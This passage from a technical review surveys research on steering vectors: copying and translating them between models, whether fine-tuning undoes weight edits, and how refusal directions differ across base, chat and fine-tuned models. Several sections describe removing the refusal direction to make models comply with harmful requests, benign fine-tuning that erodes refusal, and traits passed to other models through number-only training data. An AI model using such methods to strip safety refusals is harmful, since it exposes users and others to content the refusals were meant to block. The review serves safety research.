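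The reconstruction results do not show that later layers still use the features in the same way. The dictionaries could also explain most of the variation in activations but miss a small change that has a large effect on behaviour. The dictionaries for the chat models were trained on a quarter as much data as those for the base models, so the 9% gap may be an underestimate.

Nadaf's results provide causal evidence that fine-tuning uses directions the model already has. Removing his directions from the activations throughout a misaligning fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Since he extracted the directions before the fine-tuning, separately trained models could all have used them, which would explain why their misalignment directions are so similar. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning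 the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked more than misalignment.

One experiment suggests that transfer depends more on shared pretrained weights than on belonging to the same model family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for cats could pass from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to other models, called students, through training data made up only of numbers. A student that started from the same pretrained weights showed the preference 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. In students of four other sizes from the Qwen2.5 family, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Because the preference passed through training data, this is only indirect evidence about copying a vector between models.

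### Editing the weights before fine-tuning

Most of the experiments above applied the intervention after fine-tuning. A developer can also write an intervention into a model's weights and release the edited model, which others may then fine-tune. Fine-tuning then starts from weights that contain the intervention, but it can counteract the intervention's effect.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusal and another made answers shorter. Removing or amplifying a direction is a linear operation, so these edits can be built into the weights that write to the residual stream. They then trained all the weights of each edited model further, either with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, or with reinforcement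 learning that rewarded answers a second model rated highly.

They measured how much of the edit's effect remained after fine-tuning. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of harmful requests before the edit, 1% after it, and 51% after supervised fine-tuning. The share of the effect that remained was (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 0.47.

| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, reinforcement | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, reinforcement |
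|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, although refusals made up little of the data. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit degrades when the training data conflicts with it, since few examples directly contradicted brevity. But supervised fine-tuning also reversed the brevity edit completely in SOLAR and mostly in Qwen3, so conflicting data does not fully explain the losses. Qwen3's low score is partly an artefact, because its answers were initially so short that adding about ten tokens removed most of the effect. The two training methods used different data, so the table does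 not show that reinforcement learning inherently preserves edits better.

Fine-tuning barely changed the edits themselves. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited weights wrote along the chosen direction before the edit, after it and after fine-tuning. A recovery of 0% means fine-tuning left this strength where the edit had put it, and 100% means the strength returned to its original level. Recovery averaged 0.4% and did not exceed 2% in any run. It was 1.0% for the refusal edit under supervised fine-tuning, although most of the behaviour had come back. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, presented at ICLR 2026, gives the same upper limit of 2%.

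Glass and colleagues infer that fine-tuning restores the behaviour by other routes and leaves the edit in place. If so, removing the direction again would no longer suppress the behaviour. They did not test this or identify the other routes.

Their measurements also fit a simpler explanation, in which fine-tuning restores only a small part of what the edit removed. The amount a layer writes along a direction depends on thousands of internal signals, each with its own weight. Suppose an edit sets 10,000 equally large weights to zero, and fine-tuning restores only the weight on the signal that responds to harmful requests. The norm of the weight vector would then be 1% of its original value, because √(1/10,000) = 0.01, and its cosine with the original vector would also be 0.01. The layer could still write along the refusal direction whenever a harmful request arrived.

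Two of Glass and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Fine-tuning changed the weights' output along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, and the change had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original pattern. Nadaf also found that clearing a set of directions from the weights did not keep activations out of those directions. After one such edit, about 97% of the misalignment signal formed again within the cleared directions. Measuring the activations of Glass and colleagues' fine-tuned models would show whether refusal had returned along its old direction or in some other way.

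An edit that remains intact in the weights may no longer make the model behave as intended, so a developer has to test the behaviour again after fine-tuning. A copied steering vector may also lose its original effect even when the two models' weights closely match, because further training can change what produces the behaviour while leaving most of the weights nearly unchanged.

Glass and colleagues set the strength of each edit before fine-tuning and did not test whether a stronger one would last longer. Complete removal leaves nothing more to remove, so overshooting would be easier to study with the brevity edit. But there was little room to strengthen that edit, because amplifying the direction at full strength in every layer had already produced degenerate text in preliminary tests. The values above 1 in the table mean that further training shortened the answers beyond what the edit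 had achieved, which is not overshooting in the sense used here.

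## Experiments that translate steering vectors between different architectures

An activation in Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, and one in Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584. A steering vector from the first model is therefore too short for the second, and padding it with zeros would not make its coordinates match those of the larger model. Researchers have to translate the vector first, and most use a linear map.

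### Fitting a linear map

Mapped transfer starts by finding the matrix W and the offset b that best predict the receiver's activations A_R from the source's activations A_S on the same ordinary texts:

A_R ≈ W·A_S + b.

"Best" usually means the smallest average squared error. The offset cancels for a steering direction d, so the translated direction is W·d. Most experimenters then rescale it to a fixed length.

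Suppose the source uses two numbers per activation and the receiver uses three, and four English texts give these activations:

| Text | Source | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Match report | (1, 0) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Weather forecast | (0, 1) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Film review | (2, 1) | (4, 3, 4) |

Raising the source's first number by 1 adds (0, 1, 2) to the receiver's activation, and raising the second by 1 adds (1, 0, 0). The map therefore turns any change (x, y) in the source into (y, x, 2x) in the receiver.

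Suppose French text moves the source's average activation by d = (1, 2) compared with English text. The translated direction is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). Adding this should push the receiver towards answering in French, although nobody has run French text through it. If the receiver's own French direction is (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), the cosine between the two is 0.89, and about 12% more strength would give the same push along the receiver's own direction.

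Doubling d in the source would give (4, 2, 4), but rescaling turns this back into (0.67, 0.33, 0.67), so the overshoot is lost.

Translated vectors cannot reach some directions in the receiver at any strength. In this example, the third number of a translated vector is always twice the second, so no translated vector could affect a behaviour that depended on the third number minus twice the second. A map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B has the same limitation, because its output can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

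Least squares also tends to make translated vectors too short. When the source's activations predict the receiver's imperfectly, the least-squares predictions vary less than the real activations. Suppose each activation is a single number and the source accounts for half the variance in the receiver. A push of one standard deviation in the source then becomes a push of 0.71 standard deviations in the receiver. Without rescaling, the experimenter needs 1.41 times the strength to make up for this shrinkage, which could look like a benefit of overshooting.

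### Response languages in two Gemma models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested whether translated steering vectors could control the language in which real models respond. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on web text. For each of 20 European languages, they subtracted a model's average activations on English text from its average activations on text in that language, and translated the result into the other model. They then gave the receiving model 163 prompts, none of which asked for the target language, and counted how often it answered in that language. The table shows some results for the 9B model.

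| Language | No steering | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 1% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 1% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 0% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 0% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 0% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 0% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 0% | 55% | 0% |

Across all 20 languages, the translated vectors worked 22% of the time on average, and the 9B model's own vectors worked 32% of the time. These averages are misleading because six translated vectors worked more than half the time, twelve worked at most 4% of the time, and only Swedish and Danish fell in between.

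The Greek result suggests that the map caused the failure. The 2B model's Greek vector made that model answer in Greek 85% of the time, and the 9B model's own vector made it do so 87% of the time. Since the original vector worked and the 9B model could be steered toward Greek, the translation must have lost the part of the vector needed to produce Greek. Chen and colleagues found that vectors transferred better for languages that are more common in web text. A map fitted mostly on English is unlikely to preserve what separates Greek from other rare languages, and increasing the steering strength cannot restore a component that the map has dropped.

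The opposite happened with French and Italian, where the translated vector did far better than the receiver's own. This may be due to how Chen and colleagues set the strength. They set each activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in the target language, recalculated in the receiver. This moves the component to a natural level and no further. The 9B model's own French vector may have needed a higher strength, but they tried only one per vector.

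Results were weaker for instructions about the format of an answer. The translated vectors never beat the receiving model's own vectors, and those from the 2B model were generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect the map is at fault here too, because they extracted these vectors near the special markers in a chat prompt, which do not appear in ordinary web text.

### When the map supplies the vector

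Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between model families in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They tested eleven concepts in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, and report that translated vectors matched or beat the receiving model's own vectors in most cases. However, in their main test they fitted each map between models on the same texts that had produced the vector.

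Suppose the map predicts the receiver's activation perfectly for each of those texts, so that W·sᵢ = rᵢ for every text i. Averaging over the texts that show the concept, and separately over those that do not, gives

W·(s̄₊ − s̄₋) = r̄₊ − r̄₋.

The right-hand side is the receiver's own steering vector. The equation would hold even if the source's activations were random numbers, so success is not evidence about what the two models share. A least-squares map can normally fit its texts perfectly when there are fewer texts than source dimensions. Huang and colleagues had at most 1,000 pairs of texts per concept, and their models had at least 3,584 dimensions. The argument applies exactly to the seven concepts whose vectors they extracted by averaging.

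They also ran a better test, translating each vector with a map fitted on texts about a different concept. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the concept on two-option questions.

| Concept and receiver | No steering | Receiver's own vector | Map from same concept | Map from another concept | Random map | Copied unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction, Llama 2 | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 84.0% | 50.2% | 56.0% |
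| Accepting correction, Llama 3.1 | 81.6% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 45.5% | 48.1% |
| Preferring short-term rewards, Llama 3.1 | 61.9% | 90.5% | 89.0% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| Cooperating with other AIs, Llama 2 | 30.1% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 50.0% | 48.2% |

In these rows the vectors came from the other Llama model, which has the same width. The maps from the same concept gave results within two points of those from the receiver's own vector, as the algebra predicts. The maps from another concept also worked well, and in their case the source vector must have contributed to the result.

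Translated vectors worked less reliably on open-ended answers. For the seven concepts, vectors translated with another concept's map beat no steering in 38 of 42 two-option comparisons but in only 26 of 42 comparisons of scored free text. The receiving models' own vectors improved free text in 16 of 21 cases, so free text was harder to steer even without translation, and translation lowered the success rate further.

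With the random maps and copied vectors, most probabilities were near 50%, the level expected from guessing, which shows that the fitted map matters. But they are poor controls for the vector because Huang and colleagues did not match their lengths, and adding a vector of the wrong length may simply have disrupted the model.

For the other four concepts, Huang and colleagues tuned the strength by hand for each pair of models. Llama 3.1 scored 5.5 out of 10 for happiness without steering and 8.7 with its own vector. With Llama 2's vector, it scored 9.3 when the map used to translate the vector was fitted on texts about happiness, but only 6.7 when the map was fitted on another concept, even though they had raised the multiplier from 2.5 to 4. Multipliers for vectors of unequal length are not strictly comparable, but the extra strength evidently did not make up for the poorer translation. They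 also found that the effects of both translated vectors and the receiving models' own vectors grew with strength until the text became garbled.

### Mapping through the output vocabulary

A map between two models can also be fitted to their output vectors instead of their activations. A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the final activation gives the token's logit. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between the output vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models from one family, and used it to translate steering vectors from earlier layers. They expected this to work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a push towards certain output tokens can persist to the final layer.

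The translated vectors kept some recognisable meaning. For example, after a vector for preferring short-term rewards was translated from Llama 3 8B to 3B, its nearest output tokens included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

Lee and colleagues then steered Llama 3 8B with vectors translated from the 1B and 3B models, at a range of strengths. For seven behaviours, including sycophancy and acceptance of correction, they measured how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases, this likelihood changed with steering strength in a similar way for the translated vector and the 8B model's own vector.

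These curves are relevant to overshooting because Lee and colleagues did not rescale the translated vectors. A linear map preserves multiplication, so

A(αv) = αAv,

and strengthening a vector after translation gives the same result as strengthening it before. Each point on a curve therefore also shows what would happen if someone applied strength α in the source and carried the whole push across. The similar trends suggest that a receiver responds to a longer translated push much as it does to a longer push along its own vector.

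Lee and colleagues did not measure how far past the source model's threshold steering must go to work in the receiving model. That would require finding the strength α\* at which the source's own behaviour changes, then measuring the receiver's behaviour at α\* and at multiples of it. The two-option questions they used also cannot show when stronger steering starts to degrade ordinary text.

In a second experiment, the researchers reduced toxic output from GPT-2 models by subtracting a toxicity vector. Translated vectors mostly worked about as well as the receiving models' own vectors. They used a multiplier of 20 for the three smaller models and 4 for the largest, so a strength that suits one member of a family may be several times too large for another.

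### From small models to much larger ones

Finding a direction in a small model takes less compute than finding it in a large one, which is a practical reason to translate vectors. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) tests this in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). Oozeer and colleagues report that translated vectors changed the receiving models' outputs predictably on both tasks, and that smaller models could be used to align larger ones. They also trained nonlinear maps between base models and their fine-tunes, which let them switch a model between the two versions' behaviour.

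Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied models that can call tools, for example to search a database or send a message. These models sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but propose the harmful call anyway. The researchers found a direction associated with unsafe calls in an 8-billion-parameter model, translated it for a larger model with a map fitted only on harmless requests, and pushed the larger model's activations the opposite way. The table gives the change in unsafe calls in percentage points. For each receiving model, they applied all the directions at the same strength.

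| Direction | Ministral 3 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from the smaller model | −7.7 | −35.2 |
| Receiver's own | −10.5 | −29.9 |
| Receiver's direction for calling any tool | −10.3 | −28.4 |
| Receiver's direction from shuffled labels | +6.8 | −17.6 |
| Three random directions | Between −0.5 and +1.6 | At most 1.6 either way |

The translated direction reduced unsafe calls from 18.6% to 10.9% in the Ministral model and from 48.4% to 13.0% in the Llama model. Accuracy on legitimate tool use fell by less than one point in Ministral and did not change in Llama. A third receiver, Qwen3.5 27B, already made almost no unsafe calls, so Bonás and colleagues did not test for a reduction there.

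The controls leave some doubt about what the direction represents. In the shuffled-label control, a direction computed after randomly reassigning which requests had produced unsafe calls still had half the translated direction's effect in Llama. The measured reduction in Llama was also 12 points when one model judged the calls and 39 when another did.

Strength also affected how the translated direction compared with the receiver's own. Bonás and colleagues chose a strength separately for each direction, taking the smallest one that came close to the best effect without doing too much damage to other abilities. For the Ministral model's own direction, this rule selected a quarter of the strength in the table, and at that strength unsafe calls fell by only 2.8 points. The translated direction therefore looks better than the receiver's own when the strengths are chosen separately, but worse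 when they are equal. Because the rule prefers the smallest adequate strength, it also avoids overshooting, so the experiment cannot show whether overshooting would transfer more reliably.

A map's accuracy in predicting activations was a poor guide to how well the direction worked. On new harmless requests, the Llama map left about 60% of the variation in the receiver's activations unexplained, compared with 25% for the Ministral map, but the Llama receiver had the larger reduction. The Llama map also used only 42% of the source direction's squared length and discarded the rest before rescaling.

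*VERS* (2026) reports a similar result over a wider range of sizes. A direction from Qwen3 1.7B shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models and reduced their expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each receiving model. Using the small model to reconstruct the activations of two of the larger models captured only 33–39% of the variation, compared with 63% in the small model itself. A useful direction can evidently still work after a translation that loses most of the variation.

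### What the source vector adds

A translated vector might work because it carries something useful from the source model, or because the map sends almost any vector towards directions that matter in the receiver. Comparing it with random vectors drawn in the receiver only partly separates these explanations. The maps Bonás and colleagues fitted can only produce vectors within a few hundred of the receiver's thousands of dimensions, the ones along which ordinary activations vary most. A random vector from the full space lies almost entirely outside them.

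A stricter control is to pass a random vector through the map. Armstrong and colleagues did this for refusal, and the translated random directions had almost no effect. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), however, the effect looked non-specific for one pair of models when the control was a translated random vector, but not when the control was orthogonal to the refusal direction.

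Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, went further by replacing the vector with another plausible one. They asked a receiver model about a short story and added a translated vector computed by another model from the same story. For comparison, they replaced it with one from a different story that had the same correct answer. Both vectors had the same length, and the researchers used the known answers to set their signs.

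With one Gemma, one Llama and one Qwen model, the receivers judged moral stories correctly 93.5% of the time when the vector came from the same story, compared with 84.9% with the substitute vector and 85.9% with no vector. The source therefore contributed information specific to the story. Among three models built on Qwen, the substitute worked as well as the original. A general direction towards the correct answer had a large effect in those models, so steering can succeed even when the particular source vector adds nothing.

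In a second task, choosing story endings, the original vectors had a small advantage among the Qwen-based models and no clear advantage in the mixed group. Neither group became more accurate. Xie and colleagues passed everything through a shared space of only two dimensions, which may have removed much of the information specific to each story.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that a source vector can contribute to steering another model. The researchers transferred emotion vectors between vision-language models using maps fitted on 3,000 generic photographs. The fitting used no emotion vectors or labels, so the maps could not have reconstructed the receiver's own vector the way Huang and colleagues' maps could. Even vectors derived from text transferred through these image-fitted maps.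 The translated vectors steered the receiving models although they only modestly resembled the receivers' own vectors.

Steering also appears to transfer less completely than reading. A probe is a direction w that experimenters use to detect a concept, by calculating w · A. To use a source's probe in a receiver, Sadeghi and Becker mapped the receiver's activation back to the source with a second map M and applied the probe there:

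w · (M·A_R) = (Mᵀw) · A_R.

The probe in the receiver is therefore Mᵀw. Between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, translated probes kept 81–91% of the receiver's own above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers set in advance. A probe only has to separate two groups of activations, whereas a steering vector also has to affect the later layers.

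The main experiments differ in ways that matter for overshooting:

| Study | What it crosses | Strength in the receiver | Receiver's own vector tested | Random vectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Families | Fixed for seven concepts, tuned by hand for four | Yes | Random maps only |
| Chen and colleagues | Sizes | Calculated from the receiver's activations | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Sizes | Varied for Llama, fixed for GPT-2 | Yes | No |
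| Bonás and colleagues | Sizes | Chosen from the receiver's behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Families | Varied | Yes | Yes, through the map |

Only Huang et al. and Lee et al. kept the mapped vector's length, so only their experiments could transfer an overshoot from the source model to the receiving model. Neither study compared that length with the source model's threshold.

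### Do models converge on shared representations?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world despite differences in architecture and training data. If so, translating steering vectors between models should become easier as models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging to. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models match approximately up to a rotation.

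Steering through a linear map can succeed with less agreement than that, because a general linear map, unlike a rotation, doesn't have to preserve lengths and angles. It can stretch some directions and flatten others. Two models with quite different geometry could therefore still have a linear map between them that translates a few important vectors.

The strongest critique concerns how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that common similarity scores depend on the models' width and depth. Wider models can score higher by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. After correcting for this, the paper finds little evidence that models converge in their overall geometry, though they still tend to agree on which texts are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*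 (2026) notes that this agreement does not extend to the distances between neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend because of how it handles the best match over many layers. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. The CKA between untrained language models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained models. Some of the similarity between trained models may therefore come from their architecture. The paper also found that convergence was concentrated in input processing, before the layers that determine the answer. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probes transfer better than steering vectors, though neither study tested the connection.

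Whether a long push transfers can depend on whether the two models' representations match globally or only locally. Suppose several texts range from formal to casual, and the source places them along a straight line while the receiver places them along a semicircle. Each text has the same neighbours in both models, but a linear map turns the source's line into a single direction in the receiver. That direction follows the semicircle at its middle and is perpendicular to it at the ends, so a short push from the middle text works, while a long one leaves the curve. If models share only their local structure, overshooting should make translated vectors less reliable, unless the short push was too weak to have any effect.

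Transfer has failed in some cases but not others so far, which is hard to explain if models share either everything or nothing. Steering toward German transferred between the Gemma models, but steering toward Greek mostly did not. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) finds that refusal vectors from a Llama model generally transferred better to other Llama models than to Qwen models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* suggests that a steering vector mixes shared and model-specific components. Across ten traits, steering a model with its own vector more reliably helped it predict its own trait-bearing text than similar text from another model. A map between models may carry over some of the model-specific component along with the shared one, and raising the steering strength would then amplify both.

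## Refusal directions in base models, chat models and different families

Armstrong and colleagues' translated refusal directions made models from other families refuse harmless requests. The models may encode refusal along matching directions, encode a shared concept differently, or have nothing in common beyond similar answers. Comparing base models, chat models and further fine-tunes helps to distinguish these possibilities.

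### One direction in each chat model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in each of 13 openly released chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

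Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it largely stopped the model from refusing and adding it made the model refuse requests that gave no reason to refuse. Both terms describe the effects of interventions on the particular models and requests tested. Other directions might also be sufficient, and this one might not be necessary for other kinds of refusal, such as declining to answer a question about a person who doesn't exist. Each of the 13 models had its own direction, so the result does not show that the directions match.

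### Base models already refuse

A base model learns only to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it into a chat model that holds conversations and refuses some requests. If refusal came entirely from this fine-tuning, the base model would have no refusal direction for its fine-tunes to inherit.

A 2024 study tested refusal directions in three base models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat model built on each. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. In the Gemma and Qwen base models, adding the chat model's refusal direction raised refusal of harmful requests above 88%, and removing it almost eliminated refusal.

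In the LLaMA 1 base model, adding a refusal direction produced refusals, but removing one did not stop them. In Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's did not. The base model refused bluntly and often claimed not to understand the request, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations.

Base models may refuse because their pre-training text contains chatbot conversations. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web. Developers also shape the training text. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data, and Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was trained partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models.

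LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its training data predates ChatGPT, so chatbot text can't fully explain why base models refuse. Pythia 12B, also trained on older text, refused 13%. When a preamble introduced Pythia as a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though often by saying it lacked the ability to help. Base models may therefore be predicting what an assistant would say, using phrases that people wrote long before chatbots did. Chatbot text could still explain why directions transferred better in the two newer lineages, but those models also differ from LLaMA 1 in ability and training methods, and three lineages are too few to tell these causes apart.

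### Adding a copied direction works better than removing one

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the opposite transfer, from base model to chat model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and two models fine-tuned from it, Meta's instruct model and another developer's Tulu 3 SFT. The table gives the share of requests refused.

| Receiver and intervention | None | Receiver's own direction | Tulu's direction | Base model's direction |
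|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, removal, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Instruct, addition, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Tulu, removal, harmful requests | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Tulu, addition, harmless requests | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |

The base model's direction barely affected the instruct model. Du, Li and colleagues also report limited transfer from base to chat in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two base and chat pairs in which the chat model's direction had worked in the base model.

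Mismatched coordinates are an unlikely cause. The same researchers copied the base model's truthfulness direction into the instruct model, and across six sets of statements it worked about as well as the instruct model's own. The base model's refusal direction may contain relatively little about refusal. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects their subject matter more than whether the model will refuse. But adding the same direction made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless requests, so it must contain something relevant. The researchers added each direction at only one strength, so we don't know whether a higher strength would have worked in the instruct model.

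The Tulu direction worked much better in the instruct model, with a relative gain of 0.98 for addition and 0.64 for removal. Two developers who separately fine-tuned the same base model evidently ended up with similar refusal directions.

In all three transfers, adding a copied direction worked better than removing it, and simple geometry predicts this. Let c be the cosine between the copied direction and the receiver's own. As with any misaligned push, 1/c times the strength restores the full effect of an addition. Removal is less forgiving. If the activation has a component a along the receiver's direction and nothing else, removing the copied direction changes that component to

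a(1 − c²).

With c = 0.7, an added push keeps 70% of its effect, but removal eliminates only 49% of the component. With c = 0.3, the figures are 30% and 9%. Overshooting cannot make up the shortfall in plain removal.

This could also explain why adding a direction worked in LLaMA 1 even though removing one failed. Alternatively, refusal in that base model may not depend on any single direction.

### How far fine-tuning moves the direction

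Refusal directions also move during fine-tuning that is not meant to affect refusal. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on logical reasoning and general conversation for ten passes through the data, recomputing the refusal direction as training went on. In all three models, the direction drifted steadily from its starting point, fastest during the first pass, and it drifted strongly in the layers closest to the output.

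They then penalised changes in the activations' projection onto the original direction. An appropriate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which they take as evidence that drift is one cause of the loss. The penalty may also have protected refusal by limiting training in general, since stronger penalties reduced the models' gains on the tasks they were learning.

Even when training is meant to teach refusal, different methods can produce different refusal directions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways: on example answers, on examples with written reasoning about safety, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In all three models, each method's direction moved away from the base model's and from the other two. The directions from plain examples and from preference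 pairs stayed closest to each other. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late layers.

At a cosine similarity of 0.72, pushing along a copied refusal direction would need about 39% more strength, and removing that direction would take away only 52% of the refusal component. The differences may not be due to the training method alone, because preference training required a different set of prompts.

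Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured whether fine-tuned models still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which a cosine does not show. The study covered 138 fine-tunes, all trained on harmless data, of eight chat models from several families. They took two directions from each original model and kept them fixed. The harmfulness direction comes from activations at the end of the user's request. The second direction comes from activations just before the answer begins, and in most models it corresponds to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.

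For each direction, they measured separation as the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table shows the median ratio of separation after fine-tuning to separation before, so 1 means no change. Refusal counts as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

| Direction from the original model | 84 fine-tunes with weakened refusal | 54 fine-tunes that kept refusal |
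|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness direction | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Refusal direction | 0.43 | 0.88 |

The harmfulness direction separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had before fine-tuning, even though one of the fine-tunes complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Separation just before the answer, however, fell as refusal fell. Across all 138 models, this separation had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in harmful compliance. Within a model, the harmful requests it answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

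To test whether the signal had weakened or only changed direction, they trained new classifiers on each fine-tuned model. In the models with weakened refusal, the original classifiers kept 0.38 of their separation at the last token before the answer, and the new ones reached 0.67. Slightly less than half of the loss therefore came from a change in direction, and the rest was a real loss of separation. Some change at this token is normal in any fine-tune, since a classifier for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost separation there.

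The harmfulness direction was less stable on prompts from new sources. In models with weakened refusal, classifiers reading the end of the request kept 0.84 of their separation on these prompts, while those reading the last token before the answer kept only 0.46.

The experiment tested how well fixed directions classify requests, not how well they steer answers, so it does not show how much more strongly a fine-tune would need to be steered. It does show that refusal can weaken while recognition of harm persists. Something similar happened in reverse in Glass and colleagues' edited models, where refusal returned although the edit stayed in the weights.

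### Eleven ways to refuse

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses the same direction for every kind of refusal. They computed eleven refusal directions in each of three chat models. Some came from harmful requests, and others from requests for professional advice, requests with missing information or questions that assumed the model was human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between pairs of these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

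Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. At the strength reported, Gemma refused 92–100% of the requests it should decline and 93–100% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of response they produced. The direction from questions about human experience made Gemma mention that it was not human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

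Refusal rates close to 100% are weak evidence that the directions do the same thing, because no direction can raise refusal much further. But the researchers also tried lower strengths and found that refusals of both kinds of request rose together along every direction. They then broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders and found a small set of features common to all eleven kinds of refusal, and many others found in only one or a few.

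A shared component would explain how such different directions can have similar effects. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part of length k and a remainder orthogonal to the shared part and to the other remainders. The cosine between any two directions is then k², so cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 give k between 0.63 and 0.77. A push along any of these directions would move the activation 63–77% as far along the shared part as an equal push along the shared part alone, so matching that movement would take 1.3 to 1.6 times the strength.

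Removal again depended more on the choice of direction. After Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds of request stopped 70–87% of refusals on a common test set, depending on the model, and worked better in all three models than removing a direction computed from any one kind. The results for removing the safety direction alone are inconsistent. Refusals of harmful requests reportedly collapsed, but only 2–14% of refusals on the common test set stopped.

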